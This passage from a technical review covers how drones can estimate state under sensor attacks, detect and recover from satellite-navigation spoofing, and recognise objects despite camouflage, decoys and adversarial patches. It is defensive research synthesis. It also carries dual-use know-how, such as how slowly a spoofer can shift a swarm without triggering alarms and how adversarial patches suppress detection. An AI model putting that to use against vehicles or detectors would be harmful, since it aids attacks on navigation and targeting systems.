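*Securing State Estimation Under Sensor and Actuator Attacks* (2019) later extended the theorem to an opponent who also tampers with actuators, such as a drone's motors. The redundancy required is again twice the number of attacked components. *Attack-Resilient H2, H-infinity, and L1 State Estimator* (2018) allows a limited error instead of requiring an exact answer. Part of the state can then be unobservable after 2*k* sensors are removed, as long as errors in that part die away by themselves.

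### Why detection needs less redundancy

A system that only has to detect tampering must stay observable without any *k* of its sensors, not 2*k*. *Sensor Attack Detection Method for Encrypted State Observers* (2025) describes this condition as equivalent to being able to detect an attack on *k* sensors. An attack escapes detection only if the full set of readings, including the altered ones, matches what some other state would produce. If the intact sensors alone determine the true state, no other state can produce their readings.

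Recovering the true state is harder than detecting corruption because the software has to choose which sensors to trust. If it sets aside *k* sensors as suspect, it may have picked the wrong ones, and *k* of those that remain may still be corrupted. The intact sensors in the trusted group must therefore be enough to determine the state on their own. *Detection of Sensor Attack and Resilient State Estimation* (2018) makes this point for a class of nonlinear systems, where checking all the sensors together for corruption also requires half as much redundancy as finding a subset to trust.

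The same arithmetic applies to error-correcting codes, which protect data sent over unreliable lines. If a transmitter sends every bit twice, as 00 or 11, and the receiver gets 01, it can detect an error but cannot determine which bit is wrong. If the transmitter sends every bit three times, the receiver can correct a single error by majority vote. The Hamming distance between two valid messages is the number of places in which they differ. A code with a minimum distance of *d* can detect up to *d* − 1 errors, but it can correct them only if there are fewer than *d*/2.

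Mishra, Shoukry and colleagues (2015), in *Secure State Estimation against Sensor Attacks in the Presence of Noise*, apply the theory of error-correcting codes to sensors by treating each sensor's readings over a period as one symbol of a message. If a system can lose any *θ* sensors, but no more, and remain observable, its minimum distance is *θ* + 1. In their example, with five sensors and *θ* = 3, the system can detect up to three corrupted sensors but correct only one. If the opponent corrupts two, one sensor may fit both of two possible states, two fit only the first and two fit only the second, so the system can't tell which state is true.

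A system that corrects sensor errors may miss some that it could otherwise have detected. Suppose that two of a drone's three altimeters report 500 metres and the third reports 200. Software that corrects one error will choose 500 and fly on. If an opponent controls the two that agree, that choice is wrong. Software that only detects errors would raise the alarm whether one altimeter was wrong or two, but it would not give the drone an altitude.

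### Finding a consistent subset

When measurements are noisy, even intact sensors never agree exactly, so a difference between two readings does not prove that someone has tampered with one. The algorithm of Mishra and colleagues therefore tests whether a group of sensors is consistent over time. In their example, three noisy sensors measure a single quantity that changes by small random amounts. The opponent controls one of the sensors, which is not identified to the software.

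The software runs a separate Kalman filter for each pair of sensors (1 and 2, 1 and 3, and 2 and 3), using only that pair's readings. Over a long period, it records the residuals, which are the differences between the two sensors' readings and the filter's predictions. It then averages the squares and products of these residuals and compares the averages with the values that noise alone would produce, which engineers can calculate in advance. If the averages are too high, the software rejects the pair. Once a pair passes, the software uses the estimate from that pair's filter.

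Suppose each sensor has a typical error of 1 metre and the opponent adds 6 metres to sensor 3's readings. The filter for sensors 1 and 2 follows the true value, and its residuals look like ordinary noise. The filter for sensors 1 and 3 settles about halfway between them, 3 metres too high. Its residuals therefore average −3 metres for sensor 1 and +3 metres for sensor 3, which raises each mean square by 9 square metres. That is far more than noise would explain if the quantity changes slowly. The filter for sensors 2 and 3 fails the test in the same way.

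If the opponent adds only 20 centimetres, a pair that includes sensor 3 may pass, but its estimate will be off by about 10 centimetres. The algorithm guarantees that any group that passes gives an estimate nearly as accurate as it would if all its sensors were intact, though it is not designed to identify every corrupted sensor.

The guarantee depends on every pair containing at least one intact sensor. If false readings pull the filter's estimate away from the truth, the estimate also disagrees with that sensor's readings, which the opponent can't change to hide the discrepancy. For larger systems, the intact sensors in each group have to determine the whole state, which again requires the system to remain observable even after losing any 2*k* sensors. Mishra and colleagues allow the opponent unlimited computing power and full knowledge of the system, but assume it can't know the future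 noise of the intact sensors or switch to different sensors during the attack.

### What the protection costs

No method can fully make up for the loss of the corrupted sensors. Mishra and colleagues prove this by imagining an estimator that knows exactly which sensors the opponent controls. If the opponent makes those sensors always report zero, they carry no information, and the estimator has only the other sensors to work with. Its error is largest when the opponent controls the most useful sensors. A real estimator doesn't know which sensors are corrupted, so its worst-case error is at least as large.

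For three identical sensors measuring a fixed quantity, averaging two readings instead of three raises the typical error by only about 22 per cent. But if one sensor has a typical error of 1 metre and the other two have errors of 10 metres, an opponent who corrupts the good one raises the best possible error to about 7 metres. A system that relies on one excellent sensor and two poor backups may therefore satisfy the theorem and still be of little use after an attack.

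With a long enough testing period, the algorithm comes arbitrarily close to this lower bound with probability arbitrarily close to 1. The length of that period is critical for a fast drone. Ren and colleagues object that the method gives no estimate until the test ends, and that for some data no group passes.

The number of groups also grows quickly. With five sensors, two of them corrupted, there are ten groups of three. Mishra and colleagues simulated such a system with 20 state variables, and only the group of intact sensors passed the test. With 15 sensors, five of them corrupted, there are 3,003 groups, and with 30 sensors, ten of them corrupted, there are about 30 million. Shoukry, Nuzzo and colleagues (2014) point out in *Secure State Estimation For Cyber Physical Systems Under Sensor Attacks* that engineers must examine many combinations even to check in advance whether a system satisfies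 the theorem.

Logical reasoning can shorten the search. In Mishra and colleagues' method, a solver selects sensors that might be corrupted, and the residual test checks the rest. If the test fails, the software looks for a smaller group that also fails. If it finds that sensors 4 and 7 cannot both be intact, for example, the solver can skip every remaining combination that relies on both. In simulations with 15 sensors, a third of them corrupted, this search was about ten times as fast as trying every group. That comparison timed only the search, after the full set of filters had already run in both cases. Mishra and colleagues give no limit on the worst-case search time.

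### Sensors that fail together

All these guarantees depend on a value for *k* that cannot be derived mathematically. Ren and colleagues treat it either as an estimate based on the quality of the sensors or as a level of protection that the designer chooses. Their guarantee holds only if the opponent controls no more than *k* sensors. A higher value protects against more compromised sensors, but the software then has to discard or discount more good data.

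The theorem covers *k* corrupted sensors that work together perfectly, so it does not assume that the opponent corrupts them independently. Independence matters when the designer argues that *k* is small. Suppose five sensors each have a 5 per cent chance of being compromised on a mission. If these events are independent, the opponent will control three or more sensors on about one mission in 860. If the sensors also share a flaw that has a 2 per cent chance of exposing all five at once, a majority will be corrupted on at least one mission in 50. Reliability engineers call this a common-cause failure.

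Shared weaknesses often lie outside the sensors themselves. Xiao and colleagues find that duplicate sensors give no protection against electrical interference that travels along wiring, because it can reach all of them. Motion sensors can also respond to sound at particular frequencies, but these usually differ between models, so a tone that disturbs one may leave another unaffected. The review therefore suggests building several sensing elements that respond to different frequencies into a single motion sensor. This would also be simpler than adding whole sensors to a drone, which requires changes to its circuit board and flight software.

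Counting the separate ways an opponent can interfere is therefore more useful than counting devices. A drone might have three satellite receivers and two cameras that compare the ground with a map. One false satellite signal can give all three receivers the same wrong position, which then becomes the median of the five positions. Because devices of the same type share a weakness, the five amount to only two sources, which is enough to detect a conflict but not to resolve it. A swarm of drones that all receive the same false signal has the same problem on a larger scale. The U.S. Army's warning about extra channels also applies, because every additional receiver that repeats the false position makes it look more convincing.

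Software with an inaccurate model of the drone's motion may reject good readings even when most of the sensors are intact. If a gust of wind or a sharp turn moves the drone in a way the model does not include, the residuals of all its sensors will grow. Engineers can raise the limit on residuals to avoid these false alarms, but this lets larger false readings from an opponent go unnoticed.

### Nonlinear systems and learned sensors

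Real vehicles are not linear, although a linear model may be accurate over short periods. The limit on recovery does not depend on linearity. Mishra and colleagues observe that their coding argument also holds for nonlinear systems without noise, and *A Satisfiability Modulo Theory Approach to Secure State Reconstruction* (2015) proves the 2*k* condition for differentially flat systems, which include common models of small multi-rotor drones. Computing the estimate is harder for nonlinear systems. *Sparsity in control problems* (Ballotta, Joseph and colleagues, 2026) surveys work on estimating sensor attacks, but it uses linear models and concentrates on constant attacks.

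Engineers have made progress on some types of nonlinear system. Gootzen and Chong (2026), in *Secure estimator design for Lur'e-type systems with nonuniformly and synchronously sampled measurements*, consider systems that combine linear dynamics with a nonlinear feedback term. They prove a limit on the estimation error that does not depend on what the opponent adds to the readings, as long as the opponent controls fewer than half of the sensors and the gaps between readings are not too long. They demonstrate the method on a simulated low-voltage power grid, which is far more predictable than a drone under fire.

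Tian and colleagues take a more active approach to attacks that stay within a detector's tolerance. In their model, the opponent knows the vehicle's dynamics, control rules and alarm threshold, so it can forge readings that match the expected flight. The vehicle adds small extra movements to its planned ones. It then uses a group of secure sensors and known limits on the noise to work out the range of readings that each suspect sensor could genuinely produce. Forged readings based on the planned movements alone fall further and further outside that range. In simulation, the method exposed attacks on a drone's satellite navigation and lidar.

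This method can deal with several corrupted sensors at once, but it relies on two strong assumptions. The software has to know in advance that certain sensors are secure, and the opponent must not learn about the extra movements in time to copy them. An opponent watching the drone through a good telescope or radar might manage to copy them. The theory still uses a linear model.

Fusion becomes harder to analyse when the readings come from a trained model. A lidar produces a cloud of points, and a neural network must identify which ones form a vehicle. Even without an attack, the network may miss a vehicle or report one that isn't there. Hallyburton and Pajic address this in *Security-Aware Sensor Fusion with MATE* (2025) with software that estimates how far to trust each participant in a network. They tested it on simulated city junctions, where cars and fixed roadside sensors share information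 about the objects they detect.

Their software works out what each participant should be able to see, given the buildings and vehicles that block its view. A participant gains trust if it reports objects that trusted participants also report, and loses trust if it misses an object in plain view or reports one that others should see but don't. The software stores trust as a tally of good and bad evidence, and can count bad evidence more heavily. A participant with nine points for and one against would have a trust level of 90 per cent, and three contradictions, each counted triple, would reduce it to 47 per cent. A participant's readings have less effect on the shared picture as its trust level falls.

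In the simulations, this reduced the additional error caused by attacks by 94 per cent, and the software identified compromised participants with nearly 90 per cent accuracy. These are good results for noisy, learned detectors, which the exact theorems do not cover. However, Hallyburton and Pajic cannot prove that the trust levels will settle on the right values, because an attack may begin at any time. They also chose the attack settings at random, whereas an attacker who knew the defence might send accurate data until the system trusted it highly.

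A system that knows in advance which participants to trust can also rely less on an intact majority. Hallyburton and Pajic suggest placing a few highly trusted participants in the network to outweigh a larger number of unknown ones. *On the Impacts of Redundancy, Diversity, and Trust* (2020) develops a related idea for networks of sensors that estimate a state together, where trusted and diverse members reduce the number of connections the network needs. On a military drone, the trusted participant might be a sensor with better shielding or an encrypted link. The system then depends on that sensor as it would otherwise depend on a majority, and an opponent who corrupts it also gains its extra influence.

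## Can a vehicle detect false satellite navigation and recover its true position?

A vehicle can tolerate some corrupted sensors only if the others can still determine its position. Many small drones do not meet this condition. Most rely on GPS alone to follow a route, stay inside a boundary and return home, according to Sharifi, Ghazanfari and colleagues (2026) in *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management*. Several defences can detect a false satellite signal, but fewer can restore the true position, because that requires a second source of position that the opponent has not corrupted.

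### Why the signals are easy to jam and forge

The satellites of GPS, Europe's Galileo and similar systems (together known as GNSS) orbit about 20,000 kilometres up. Their signals are weaker than the thermal noise in a receiver by the time they reach the ground, so even a low-power transmitter nearby can drown them out.

Each satellite transmits a repeating pattern called the spreading code, along with a navigation message that describes its orbit and clock. The receiver times the arrival of the code to work out its distance from the satellite. Signals from four satellites are enough to calculate the receiver's three coordinates and the error of its clock. An error of a millionth of a second in the arrival time changes the measured distance by 300 metres.

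Civilian satellite navigation codes and message formats are public, so any manufacturer can build a receiver, but an opponent can also imitate the signals. The opponent can alter the message, the arrival times or both, and a defence that protects one may not protect the other.

### Checking the signal itself

The cheapest way to detect false signals is to check for unusual signal strength. In *GNSS Jamming and Spoofing Monitoring Using Low-Cost COTS Receivers*, Kriezis, Chen and colleagues (2026) used receivers that cost less than $400 each. Their software compares the total radio power in the GPS band with the strength of each satellite signal relative to the noise. Jamming adds noise, so every extra decibel of power lowers the relative strength by about a decibel. If a signal is stronger than this relationship predicts, it may be forged.

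Kriezis and colleagues set their alarm threshold in California, aiming for about one false alarm every 12 days, then tested the receivers at Jammertest 2024 in Norway, an annual event where the organisers jam and spoof real signals in the open air. The receivers detected interference more than 99 per cent of the time, but correctly labelled spoofing only 53 to 67 per cent of the time using geostationary satellites, whose signals are unusually steady, and at most 3 per cent using GPS satellites. In two of the seven spoofing tests, the receiver never locked onto the false signals, so there was nothing to label. The receivers were stationary, and a spoofer can adjust its power to look normal.

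A vehicle with several antennas can detect spoofing by checking which direction signals come from. Genuine signals arrive from all over the sky, whereas those from a spoofer with one antenna all arrive from the same direction. But Sharifi and colleagues, discussing defences against jamming, note that antenna arrays are often too large, heavy and power-hungry for small multi-rotor drones. Larger vehicles can carry them but can't rely on direction alone. *Distributed Multi-Antenna GPS Spoofing Attack using Off-the-Shelf Devices* describes a spoofer with several antennas that evaded such checks in a shielded test chamber.

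### Authenticating the message and the timing

Since July 2025, Galileo has offered civilian users a service called OSNMA for verifying its navigation messages. Each satellite broadcasts its data with a short tag calculated from the data and a secret key, which the system releases only later. The receiver checks that the key belongs to Galileo's official chain of keys, then recalculates the tag and compares it with the one it received. A forger would have to produce a valid tag before the key became public.

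To use OSNMA, Galileo's message authentication service, compatible receivers need only the right software and Galileo's public keys. Since December 2025, all newly registered trucks and buses in the EU have had to carry a tachograph that supports the service, according to the European GNSS Service Centre's *Celebrating one year of Galileo OSNMA* (2026). The centre also plans to authenticate GPS messages. It states that the service does not prevent spoofing or protect against jamming.

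The tag protects the contents of the message but not its arrival time. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *GalSAS-SDR-SIM* that a signal can carry genuine data and still give a false distance. The check also depends on the receiver's own clock being trustworthy. In *Practical Spoofing Attacks against Galileo OSNMA with Time-Synchronization Manipulation*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) confirmed this weakness on two commercial receivers.

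A second Galileo service will authenticate the timing as well, by encrypting the spreading code on another frequency. The receiver downloads encrypted copies of short code fragments in advance and records the signal when each fragment is due. Once the satellites release the key, the receiver decrypts its copy and checks that the recording matches at the expected time. It can therefore confirm a measurement only after making it, and it needs storage for the fragments and hardware for the extra frequency. Internal tests began in December 2025, according to the European GNSS Service Centre's *Galileo Signal Authentication Service underway* (2025), and the service was still under development in August 2026. Neither service helps a drone that cannot receive the signals.

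### Motion sensors and slow attacks

Accelerometers and gyroscopes need no radio signal, and most drones already carry them for stability. Software calculates position by adding up acceleration to get speed, then adding up speed to get distance. Errors add up too, so a constant acceleration error of 0.01 metres per second squared puts the position off by 18 metres after one minute and 1.8 kilometres after ten.

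Motion sensors can therefore expose a sudden jump in the satellite position, but a slow drift may look like their own error. An alarm that examines one residual at a time is poorly suited to slow attacks. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) test, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954, adds up small discrepancies instead:

*S*(*t*) = max(0, *S*(*t* − 1) + *r*(*t*) − *k*), with an alarm when *S*(*t*) > *h*

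Here *r* is the residual, *k* an allowance for noise and *h* the alarm threshold. A second sum tracks errors in the opposite direction.

In the earlier Kalman filter example, noise alone produced residuals with a typical size of 5 metres. Suppose the allowance *k* is 2.5 metres, the threshold *h* is 25 metres and an attack shifts the residuals by an average of 5 metres. The sum grows by about 2.5 metres per reading and triggers the alarm after about ten readings. The rule that rejects single residuals above 15 metres would take about 44 readings on average to detect the same attack, and would raise slightly more false alarms. However, an attack that shifts the residuals by less than 2.5 metres may go unnoticed for a long time. Engineers can lower the allowance to catch it, but must accept either more false alarms or a longer wait.

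### Other ways to find a position

Wi-Fi access points and mobile-phone masts can provide an approximate position without satellites. *GNSS Spoofing Detection Based on Opportunistic Position Information* (Liu and Papadimitratos, 2025) combines these positions with readings from a phone's motion sensors. The software fits a smooth path that agrees with the measured speed and acceleration, then checks whether the satellite position is too far from that path. The method needs no new hardware on a phone, but a drone might need an extra radio and access to a database of transmitters.

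Liu and Papadimitratos also tested their method at Jammertest 2024, with Android phones mounted in a vehicle. Using network positions alone, it detected 36 to 54 per cent of the false satellite positions, at false-alarm rates of 5 to 15 per cent, and adding motion sensors improved detection. The full method reduced the median position error under attack from 170 metres to 36. The mean error fell only from 371 metres to 261, because the test took place around a village with few networks and the software often had no recent network position to use. With simulated networks in a city, network positions alone detected 81 to 96 per cent of the false positions.

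Near a front line, many networks may be damaged or switched off. The databases that list their locations can also be wrong. *WILD Attack* (2026) found that four widely used Wi-Fi location services, including Google's and Apple's, accepted falsified reports and that the effects lasted for weeks.

A vehicle can find its position without radio by matching camera images to a map, as some Ukrainian long-range drones do. It needs a stored map, enough computing power and a view of features that appear on the map. Park and Yoo (2026), in *Rigid-Covert GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms*, tested a simple version in simulation, with a downward-facing camera and five coloured markers at known positions. The camera tracked the drone's displacement to within about 6 centimetres as long as the drone stayed within about 4 metres of its starting point. Beyond that, the error rose sharply as markers left the field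 of view. Real terrain offers more landmarks, but darkness, cloud, snow or battle damage can hide or change them.

### A swarm that shifts as one

Drones that fly together can compare their positions. Each drone reports the position it gets from satellite navigation, and short-range radios measure the distances between drones. If an opponent sends one drone false satellite signals, that drone's reported position will no longer fit the measured distances.

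Park and Yoo's study, published in August 2026, examines what happens when false signals shift every drone's position by the same amount. Suppose two drones are at the 100-metre and 110-metre marks of a road, but both report positions 50 metres further on. They report 150 and 160 metres, which are still 10 metres apart, so the measured distance agrees. More generally, if every reported position *z* changes to *z* + *c*, then

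(*z*₁ + *c*) − (*z*₂ + *c*) = *z*₁ − *z*₂

The shift *c* cancels out, so no check that uses only relative positions and distances can detect it, no matter how many drones take part or how accurately they measure.

Park and Yoo confirmed this by reproducing a published detector that checks whether reported positions are compatible with measured distances. They set it to give false alarms in 5 per cent of normal runs. It flagged only one of 60 attacks (1.7 per cent), so an alarm was no more likely during an attack than in a normal run.

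An exact shift of a large swarm is an idealisation, but an experiment with real equipment has come close on a small scale. In *GNSS-WASP*, Tibaldo, Sathaye and colleagues (2025) deceived two receivers 1,000 metres from the attack's reference point while preserving the distance between them to within 0.97 metres on average. When Park and Yoo added a proportional error to their simulated swarm, a distance check still detected only 7 per cent of attacks.

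Each drone's motion sensors provide evidence from outside this blind spot. In simulated flights using ArduPilot, a widely used open-source autopilot, the built-in alarms did not go off as the false position drifted. Park and Yoo then analysed the flight records with a separate monitor, which checked for a persistent difference between the position predicted from the motion sensors and the satellite position. It raised an alarm in all 20 attack runs at each of four drift rates, from 2 to 20 centimetres per second. In a further set of runs, it detected all ten attacks at 1 centimetre per second but only one in ten at half that rate. It also gave a false alarm in one of ten normal flights, but ten flights are too few to estimate the false-alarm rate well.

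The monitor could not recover the swarm's true position. An alarm would indicate that the satellite position was wrong but not by how much, and errors from the drones' motion sensors would keep accumulating.

### A few trusted references

Park and Yoo propose giving some of the drones a reference, which is a source of absolute position that does not depend on satellites. It could be a camera that recognises landmarks, a link to fixed radio beacons or a separately authenticated navigation signal. One reference is enough to reveal a common shift, but recovering every drone's position takes at least three that are not in a straight line.

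The software first uses the distances between drones to reconstruct the shape of the swarm. These distances don't determine where the shape is on the map, which way it faces or whether it is a mirror image. To work these out, the software tries every group of three references, fits the shape to their positions and keeps the fit that agrees with the most references. That fit gives the position of every drone, including those with no reference of their own.

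In simulations of eight ArduPilot drones, four of which had references, a false drift of 20 centimetres per second produced a satellite error of about 10.1 metres. Over 20 runs, the method's median position error for the four drones without references was 0.39 metres. In another test, which took its references from the simulated camera instead of artificial position data, the error was 7.1 centimetres under 3.2 metres of drift. Park and Yoo kept that test within the area where the camera worked well.

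Every result in the August study comes from simulation, with no radio transmissions or physical drones. Park and Yoo also assume that the opponent cannot forge the measured distances or interfere with communication inside the swarm. The phones in Norway relied on sparse, noisy networks, and their much larger errors give some idea of how unreliable a real reference can be.

The method tolerates a minority of compromised references. If *f* of them are false, the swarm needs at least 2*f* + 1 references so that the intact ones form a majority, and at least *f* + 3 so that three intact ones remain. Tolerating one false reference therefore requires four in total, and tolerating two requires five. In simulation, the error was 0.31 metres with a quarter of the references compromised and 2.27 metres with half. Once half or more are false, the software can no longer identify the intact group.

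Errors shared between references are also dangerous. In one test, shared errors in 10 per cent of the references cut the detection rate from 100 per cent to 17 per cent. Computing time is a problem for larger swarms. With 64 drones, each recovery took 139 milliseconds, too slow for the intended ten updates per second.

### How slow can an attack be and still trigger an alarm?

The references used to check satellite positions also have errors. A camera's alignment with its map, for example, may gradually slip, and an opponent can disguise an attack as this drift. If a reference drifts at up to γ centimetres per second during a flight of *T* seconds, its difference from the satellite position can grow to γ*T* centimetres even without an attack. An alarm with a lower threshold could therefore go off during normal flights.

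Now suppose an attack begins at time *t*ₛ and pushes the satellite position away at *v* centimetres per second. In the worst case, the reference drifts in the same direction and cancels part of the difference. By the end of the flight, the difference is *v*(*T* − *t*ₛ) − γ*T*. It exceeds the alarm threshold of γ*T* only if

*v* > 2γ/(1 − *t*ₛ/*T*)

The right-hand side is the detection floor, the slowest attack that the alarm can detect. Park and Yoo simulated 80-second flights in which the attack began at 20 seconds, so *t*ₛ/*T* was 0.25. With γ at 2 centimetres per second, the ideal floor is 5.3 centimetres per second. Over the remaining 60 seconds, an attack at that rate moves the satellite position by 320 centimetres. Drift masks 160 centimetres of this, and the other 160 just reach the threshold.

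Noise in the reference raised the measured detection floor by about 1.3 centimetres per second, to about 6.6 centimetres per second. An opponent who kept the shift just below this rate could move the swarm nearly 4 metres during the flight without being detected. Longer flights lower the floor towards 2γ, but the total undetected shift can still grow. By the ideal formula, it equals 2γ*T*, or 24 metres over ten minutes. A fixed beacon that doesn't drift would leave only the part of the floor caused by noise.

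The formula assumes a constant rate of attack and an alarm that depends only on the size of the difference. A sequential test such as CUSUM can also detect when the difference begins to change at a new rate. With at least ten seconds of data from before the attack, Park and Yoo's software estimated when it started with an average error of 0.4 to 3.4 seconds. But if the attack begins when the drift does and grows in the same way, there is no change to detect, and these measurements cannot distinguish the two.

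### Detecting that the transmitter is too close

In November, *Detecting Formation-Preserving GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms through Transmitter Parallax* (Park and Yoo, 2026) proposed a test that needs no trusted references. It examines the signal arrival times from which receivers calculate their positions. These times contain evidence of spoofing that the calculated positions do not, because a practical spoofer is kilometres away, while a real satellite is about 20,000 kilometres away.

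A satellite's signal has an almost perfectly flat wavefront across a swarm 90 metres wide. A signal from a transmitter 5 kilometres away has a curved wavefront, so it reaches the drones at the edge slightly late. The extra distance is approximately *q*²/(2*d*), where *q* is a drone's distance from the centre of the swarm and *d* is the distance to the transmitter. For a drone 45 metres from the centre, this is about 20 centimetres. The opponent cannot flatten the curve by delaying the whole signal, because the delay affects every drone equally.

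The test uses the satellite receivers and distance measurements that a cooperative swarm already has. It removes the effects of clock errors and possible delays, then checks whether the remaining pattern fits a nearby source. In simulations with real satellite orbits, 16 drones in straight flight detected a transmitter 5 kilometres away in 13 to 60 per cent of ten-second periods, depending on where the satellites were. A check on the distances between reported positions detected it in at most 5 per cent of periods. The permitted false-alarm rate was about one period in 500.

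Turning in formation helps because the drones then move at different velocities, which creates a second pattern in the Doppler shift, the change in a signal's frequency caused by motion. With receivers that measured this shift precisely, a turning swarm detected the attack in every period. A wider swarm also helps because the curvature grows with the square of the width. In straight flight, the maximum distance at which a swarm detected at least half of the attacks was 3.4 to 5.6 kilometres for a swarm 90 metres wide and 42 to 65 kilometres for one 300 metres wide.

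An attacker cannot hide this kind of attack by moving the false position slowly, because the curvature depends on how far away the transmitter is. In simulation, a turning swarm with precise receivers raised the alarm after 1.5 seconds when the false position moved at 1 metre per second, the only rate simulated.

The test can show that a source is nearby, but it cannot recover the swarm's position, and it would miss a perfectly uniform shift. The results come only from simulation. The 13 to 60 per cent figure assumes that receiver noise changes independently from one second to the next. If errors persist for two seconds or more, detection in straight flight falls to between 0 and 12 per cent, while a turning swarm with precise receivers still detects every attack. Park and Yoo have not yet measured how long such errors last in small receivers, so it is unclear whether a real swarm could use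 the test without turning.

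## Can object recognition withstand camouflage, decoys and altered inputs?

A drone that knows its position still has to recognise what its camera shows. It usually relies on a detector, a neural network trained on labelled images. The detector draws a box around each object it finds and gives the box a label, such as "truck", and a confidence score. The system ignores boxes that score below a set threshold. An opponent can therefore hide a real vehicle by lowering its score, or set out a decoy for the detector to find. Detectors also make mistakes when nobody is interfering, and a remedy for one kind of mistake may not fix another.

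### Four causes of error

Fog, motion blur or a cracked lens may remove the detail the drone needs to find howitzers near the compound. Training on degraded images helps the detector use whatever detail is left, but only a clearer view or another sensor can supply what is missing.

The image may instead be sharp but unlike anything in the training data, a problem called distribution shift. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023) gives the example of a model with no training data from below-freezing weather, which will not be accurate in the cold. Dirt on a sensor can shift the data gradually, and so can slow changes in the landscape. Even an update to the sensor's software can cause a shift. The remedy is training data that better represent the conditions of use. (Whether a system can notice that an input is unfamiliar is a separate question.)

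An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that a trained model gets it wrong. The altered image still contains the information needed to recognise a howitzer, and a person often can, but the alteration exploits how the model weighs that information.

A simplified model shows how deliberate changes to an image differ from noise. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, counting a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel. Suppose a model multiplies each number by a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01 and adds the results to get a score. If noise changes every value by 0.01 in a random direction, the effects mostly cancel and the score shifts by about 0.04. An opponent who knows the weights can choose the direction of each change so that every change moves the score the same way, shifting it by 15. A detector that copes well with noise can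 therefore still fail against deliberate changes of the same size.

A detector may work as intended and still be fooled by a good decoy, even though the image is accurate. If a dummy howitzer looks the same as a real one, the image cannot change the odds that it is real. If four of the five apparent howitzers in an area are dummies, each has a 20 per cent chance of being real, both before and after the detector processes the image. A more robust detector would only label all five as howitzers more consistently.

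### Weather, camouflage and shortcuts

In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, Woo and Lee (2026) compared the effects of weather and deliberate interference on a detector that finds cars from above. They measured average precision, a score from 0 to 100 that rewards finding real objects and penalises false detections. Simulated snow, rain, fog and changes of light and colour reduced the score from 56 to 34. When they digitally added an adversarial patch, a pattern designed to suppress detection, to the car roofs, the score fell to 6 in the original images and 7 in the weather-altered ones.

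A patch with a random pattern also reduced the score, to 20. Much of the drop therefore came from covering the roof with something unusual, and the rest from the pattern's design. The detector was YOLOv3, a 2018 model, and the patch designer had full access to it.

Ordinary military camouflage causes a different difficulty because it can cover the details that distinguish similar vehicles. *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (2026) uses a training set with only 24 photographs of each of 15 types of military vehicle. Its camouflage test consists of 303 photographs of seven of these types under foliage, netting or multispectral covers, which hide a vehicle from more than one kind of sensor. Most are close-ups taken from the ground, so the vehicle is easy to find but hard to tell apart from similar types. A drone that has to tell a Russian T-90 tank from a German-made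 Leopard 2 could therefore confuse an enemy with a friend.

A model trained on limited data can also learn the wrong cue. An article from the U.S. Naval Institute suggests that a model might learn that warships have grey hulls while container ships are black, blue or green. Repainting a destroyer could then be enough to disguise it. Navies painted ships to deceive long before AI, and the dazzle patterns of the First World War made it hard for submarine crews to judge a ship's heading.

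Such shortcuts can make a model look robust when it isn't. *SRAW-Attack* (2026) examines recognition in synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which builds an image from radar echoes collected along a flight path. In some models, the most influential parts of the image were in the background. Altering the target barely affects such a model because it hardly uses the target. But it could fail when a familiar vehicle moves to different ground.

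### Training against the worst case

Adversarial training exposes a model to altered images while it is still learning. Ordinary training looks for the model weights, θ, that give the lowest average loss, a number that measures how wrong the model's answers are. Adversarial training solves a harder problem:

minimise over θ the average of [ maximum over allowed changes δ of loss(*f*θ(*x* + δ), *y*) ]

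Here *x* is an image, *y* its correct label and *f*θ the model with weights θ. The inner step searches for the allowed change that most increases the model's error on each image, and the outer step adjusts the weights to reduce that error. The two steps alternate throughout training, so the changes are updated as the model improves. In practice, the inner search finds a strong change but not necessarily the worst one, so the method doesn't guarantee that the model will withstand every allowed change.

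The choice of allowed changes is in effect a threat model. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *PBCAT*, trained a detector simultaneously on strong changes to small areas and barely visible changes to the whole image. They then tested it on people carrying a printed patch or wearing patterned clothing that covered most of the body. Every attack was adaptive, meaning its designer knew the defence. The table gives average precision for their method and some alternatives.

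| Defence | Ordinary images | Printed patch | Clothing with a repeated pattern | Camouflage-style clothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.2 | 37.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Removing suspected patches (Jedi) | 92.3 | 64.4 | 2.3 | 0.7 |
| Training on small changes to the whole image (AdvOD) | 95.9 | 56.1 | 30.5 | 39.6 |
| Training on both kinds of change (PBCAT) | 95.4 | 77.6 | 60.2 | 56.4 |

Jedi, which finds and removes suspicious areas, helped against patches but was almost useless against clothing. Training on patches alone was no better than no defence, even against patches. The combined method did best, but its success depended on the detector. With a different type of network, it scored only 16.8 against the repeated pattern.

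These tests used digital images, and the clothing appeared on a computer-generated person. Li and colleagues also ran their detector on four videos of real people in such clothing, and it found the people in most frames.

Ordinary accuracy fell only slightly here, from 96.2 to 95.4, but the drop can be larger. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images*, added images with artificial patches to a thermal detector's training set. When these made up a fifth or more of the set, average precision on ordinary images fell by more than 10 per cent. One likely reason is that many weak cues are useful together in ordinary images, but an opponent can manipulate them all at once to mislead the model. A model that learns to ignore these cues is harder to fool but loses some useful information. Li and colleagues consider it an open question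 whether this trade-off is unavoidable.

Training against stronger changes does not always produce a stronger model. When Li and colleagues doubled the width of the training patches, the score against printed patches fell from 78 to 63, perhaps because the larger patches hid too much of the object for the model to learn from. *ARMOR* (2026), a study of radar recognition, notes that adversarial training also often needs a wider or deeper network, which takes longer to process each image. The extra computation matters on a small drone with a limited battery.

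### What a certificate covers

Certified robustness is a proof that no change within a stated size can alter a model's output. One way to obtain it is randomised smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter analysed in 2019. The system makes many copies of an image, adds fresh noise to each, classifies them all and reports the most common answer. The noise is bell-shaped, with a typical size of σ for each colour value. If the most common answer has probability *p*, no change smaller than the certified radius can alter it. The radius is at least

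*R* = σ × Φ⁻¹(*p*)

Φ(*z*) is the probability that a quantity with a bell-shaped (normal) distribution is less than *z* standard deviations above its average, and Φ⁻¹ gives the *z* for a given probability. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the colour values.

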